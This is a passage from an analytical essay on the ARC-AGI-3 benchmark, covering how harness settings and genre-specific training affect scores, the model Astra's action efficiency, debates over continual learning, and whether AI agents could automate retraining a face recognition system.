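OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with them, compared with an official score of 7.8%. That is nearly five times as high, so the "tripled" in the title presumably refers to a different baseline.

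According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as long as a company didn't develop them for the benchmark and offers them to all its customers. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the games. An earlier experiment shows why. With a hand-designed harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an environment the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness solved one known problem, much as drawn masks did, but the solution didn't work in the unfamiliar environment.

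The Provider Adapter seems a reasonable basis for comparing Astra with people, who also remember their earlier moves without writing everything down. The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. ARC Prize also expects a system with general intelligence to be able to succeed with the Standard harness.

### What Astra's result means

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. It had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for recording object positions, the rules it had inferred and its plans.

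ARC Prize nevertheless doesn't call Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The games are much more orderly than work and daily life, with fixed rules, definite goals, and actions that always have the same effect in the same situation.

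Counting actions also measures only the experience a system gains inside a game, and not what the model learned in training, which belongs to the priors in Chollet's formula. Restricting the games to core knowledge is meant to address this, but it works less well once developers know the format and can train on similar games.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning considers this pattern typical of training on data from the same genre, although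 his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Because these results concern Opus 5, they are only a reason to run similar private tests on Astra.

Researchers disagree about how much such a benchmark could prove even without this problem. In the spring, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. Astra's score is strong evidence that a model with fixed parameters can quickly learn new rules within this class, but much weaker evidence about recognising faces, where the difficulty is perceptual and there may be no short rule to find.

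### Does learning have to last?

Astra's memory of a game is lost when the conversation ends unless somebody stores it. In 2025 and 2026, people disagreed about whether this matters for general intelligence.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to replacing human workers. A new employee may be of little use at first but improves over months by noticing her mistakes and getting to know the job, while a language model starts each session with the same abilities. Patel compares using written notes to make up for this with teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who each play once and leave instructions for the next. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the instructions were.

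Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a different view when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He thought broad training and a long context might take models most of the way without a separate ability to learn on the job. A context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) can hold what a person would need days to take in, and the model can use all of it at once.

The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support Amodei. Keeping more of its earlier reasoning raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same effort, without changing its parameters. But each game is separate, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system gets better at playing over months or can still use what it learned months earlier.

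Much depends on whether a lesson can be put into words. Astra's notes worked well because the rules of a game are short, but few people could write instructions for recognising somebody by the eyes and forehead. An operator could put example photographs in the context instead, but if each took 1,000 tokens, a million-token context would hold only 1,000. Even the smaller training set that Deng and colleagues used for their face networks contained 5.1 million photographs.

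Frequent retraining can fill this gap for skills that many customers need. It worked for masks, where several companies had much better products within months. It works less well for knowledge that only one workplace has, or that the developer isn't allowed to collect. Retraining also takes time, and a border authority that needed an answer in April 2020 couldn't have waited for July's version. Updating a model's parameters while it is in use would be faster, but with current methods the model still tends to lose older skills or learn little.

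Chollet's definition doesn't settle the dispute. For simplicity, the learner in his formula starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, although he notes that the formula could be extended to learning over a lifetime, as people and animals do. A system that learned every new task quickly and then forgot it could therefore get a high score, even though most employers would find it frustrating to work with.

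### If AI agents did the engineering

Developers could also automate the work that people did in 2020. AI agents might monitor a face recognition system, notice that rejections were rising, look at the rejected photographs, draw masks on old photographs, then train and test a new network. The recognition network would still be a skill program. But Chollet points out that developer-aware and system-centric generalisation become the same thing if the developer counts as part of the system. If agents did the developer's job, the learner would be the whole pipeline, including the agents.

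Parts of this already exist. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the refinement loop as the defining theme of that year's competition. In this loop, a system proposes a program for one task and repeatedly improves it using feedback on how well it works. In another test of Astra, ARC Prize let the model write its own code while it played. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols. It also wrote a tool that compared its predictions with what happened in the game, a kind of check that the border gates of 2020 couldn't do.

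Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. It's hard to judge how autonomous this was without details of how much people prepared. Sol's official score was only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning unfamiliar games, so this may be a rather different ability from carrying out a well-documented engineering procedure.

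A pipeline that repaired the mask problem today would have an advantage over the engineers of 2020, because its models were probably trained on text about mask augmentation. In Chollet's terms, its priors would be high, so its success would count for little. A better test would use a shift that nobody has written about, and record how many labelled photographs and training runs the agents needed and how often a person had to step in. The engineers had priors too, since altering training pictures was already an old technique in 2020 and they only had to think of applying it to masks.

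People might still choose the objective. The organisers of the 2021 competition decided how to weigh errors on bare faces against errors on masked ones, and an airport may reasonably want to make such decisions itself. Leaving that choice to people wouldn't disqualify the pipeline under Chollet's definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

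The agents would also need a source of correct answers. More intelligence doesn't remove the limits on learning from unlabelled data, but an agent could get around them as an engineer would, by asking officers to check a sample of rejected travellers or by working out that a photo keeps its label when a mask is drawn on it. An agent that could do this only for face recognition would be a very good automated engineer in that field. To count as a general learner, it would have to do the same for a failing sepsis alarm or electricity forecast, without anybody redesigning it first.
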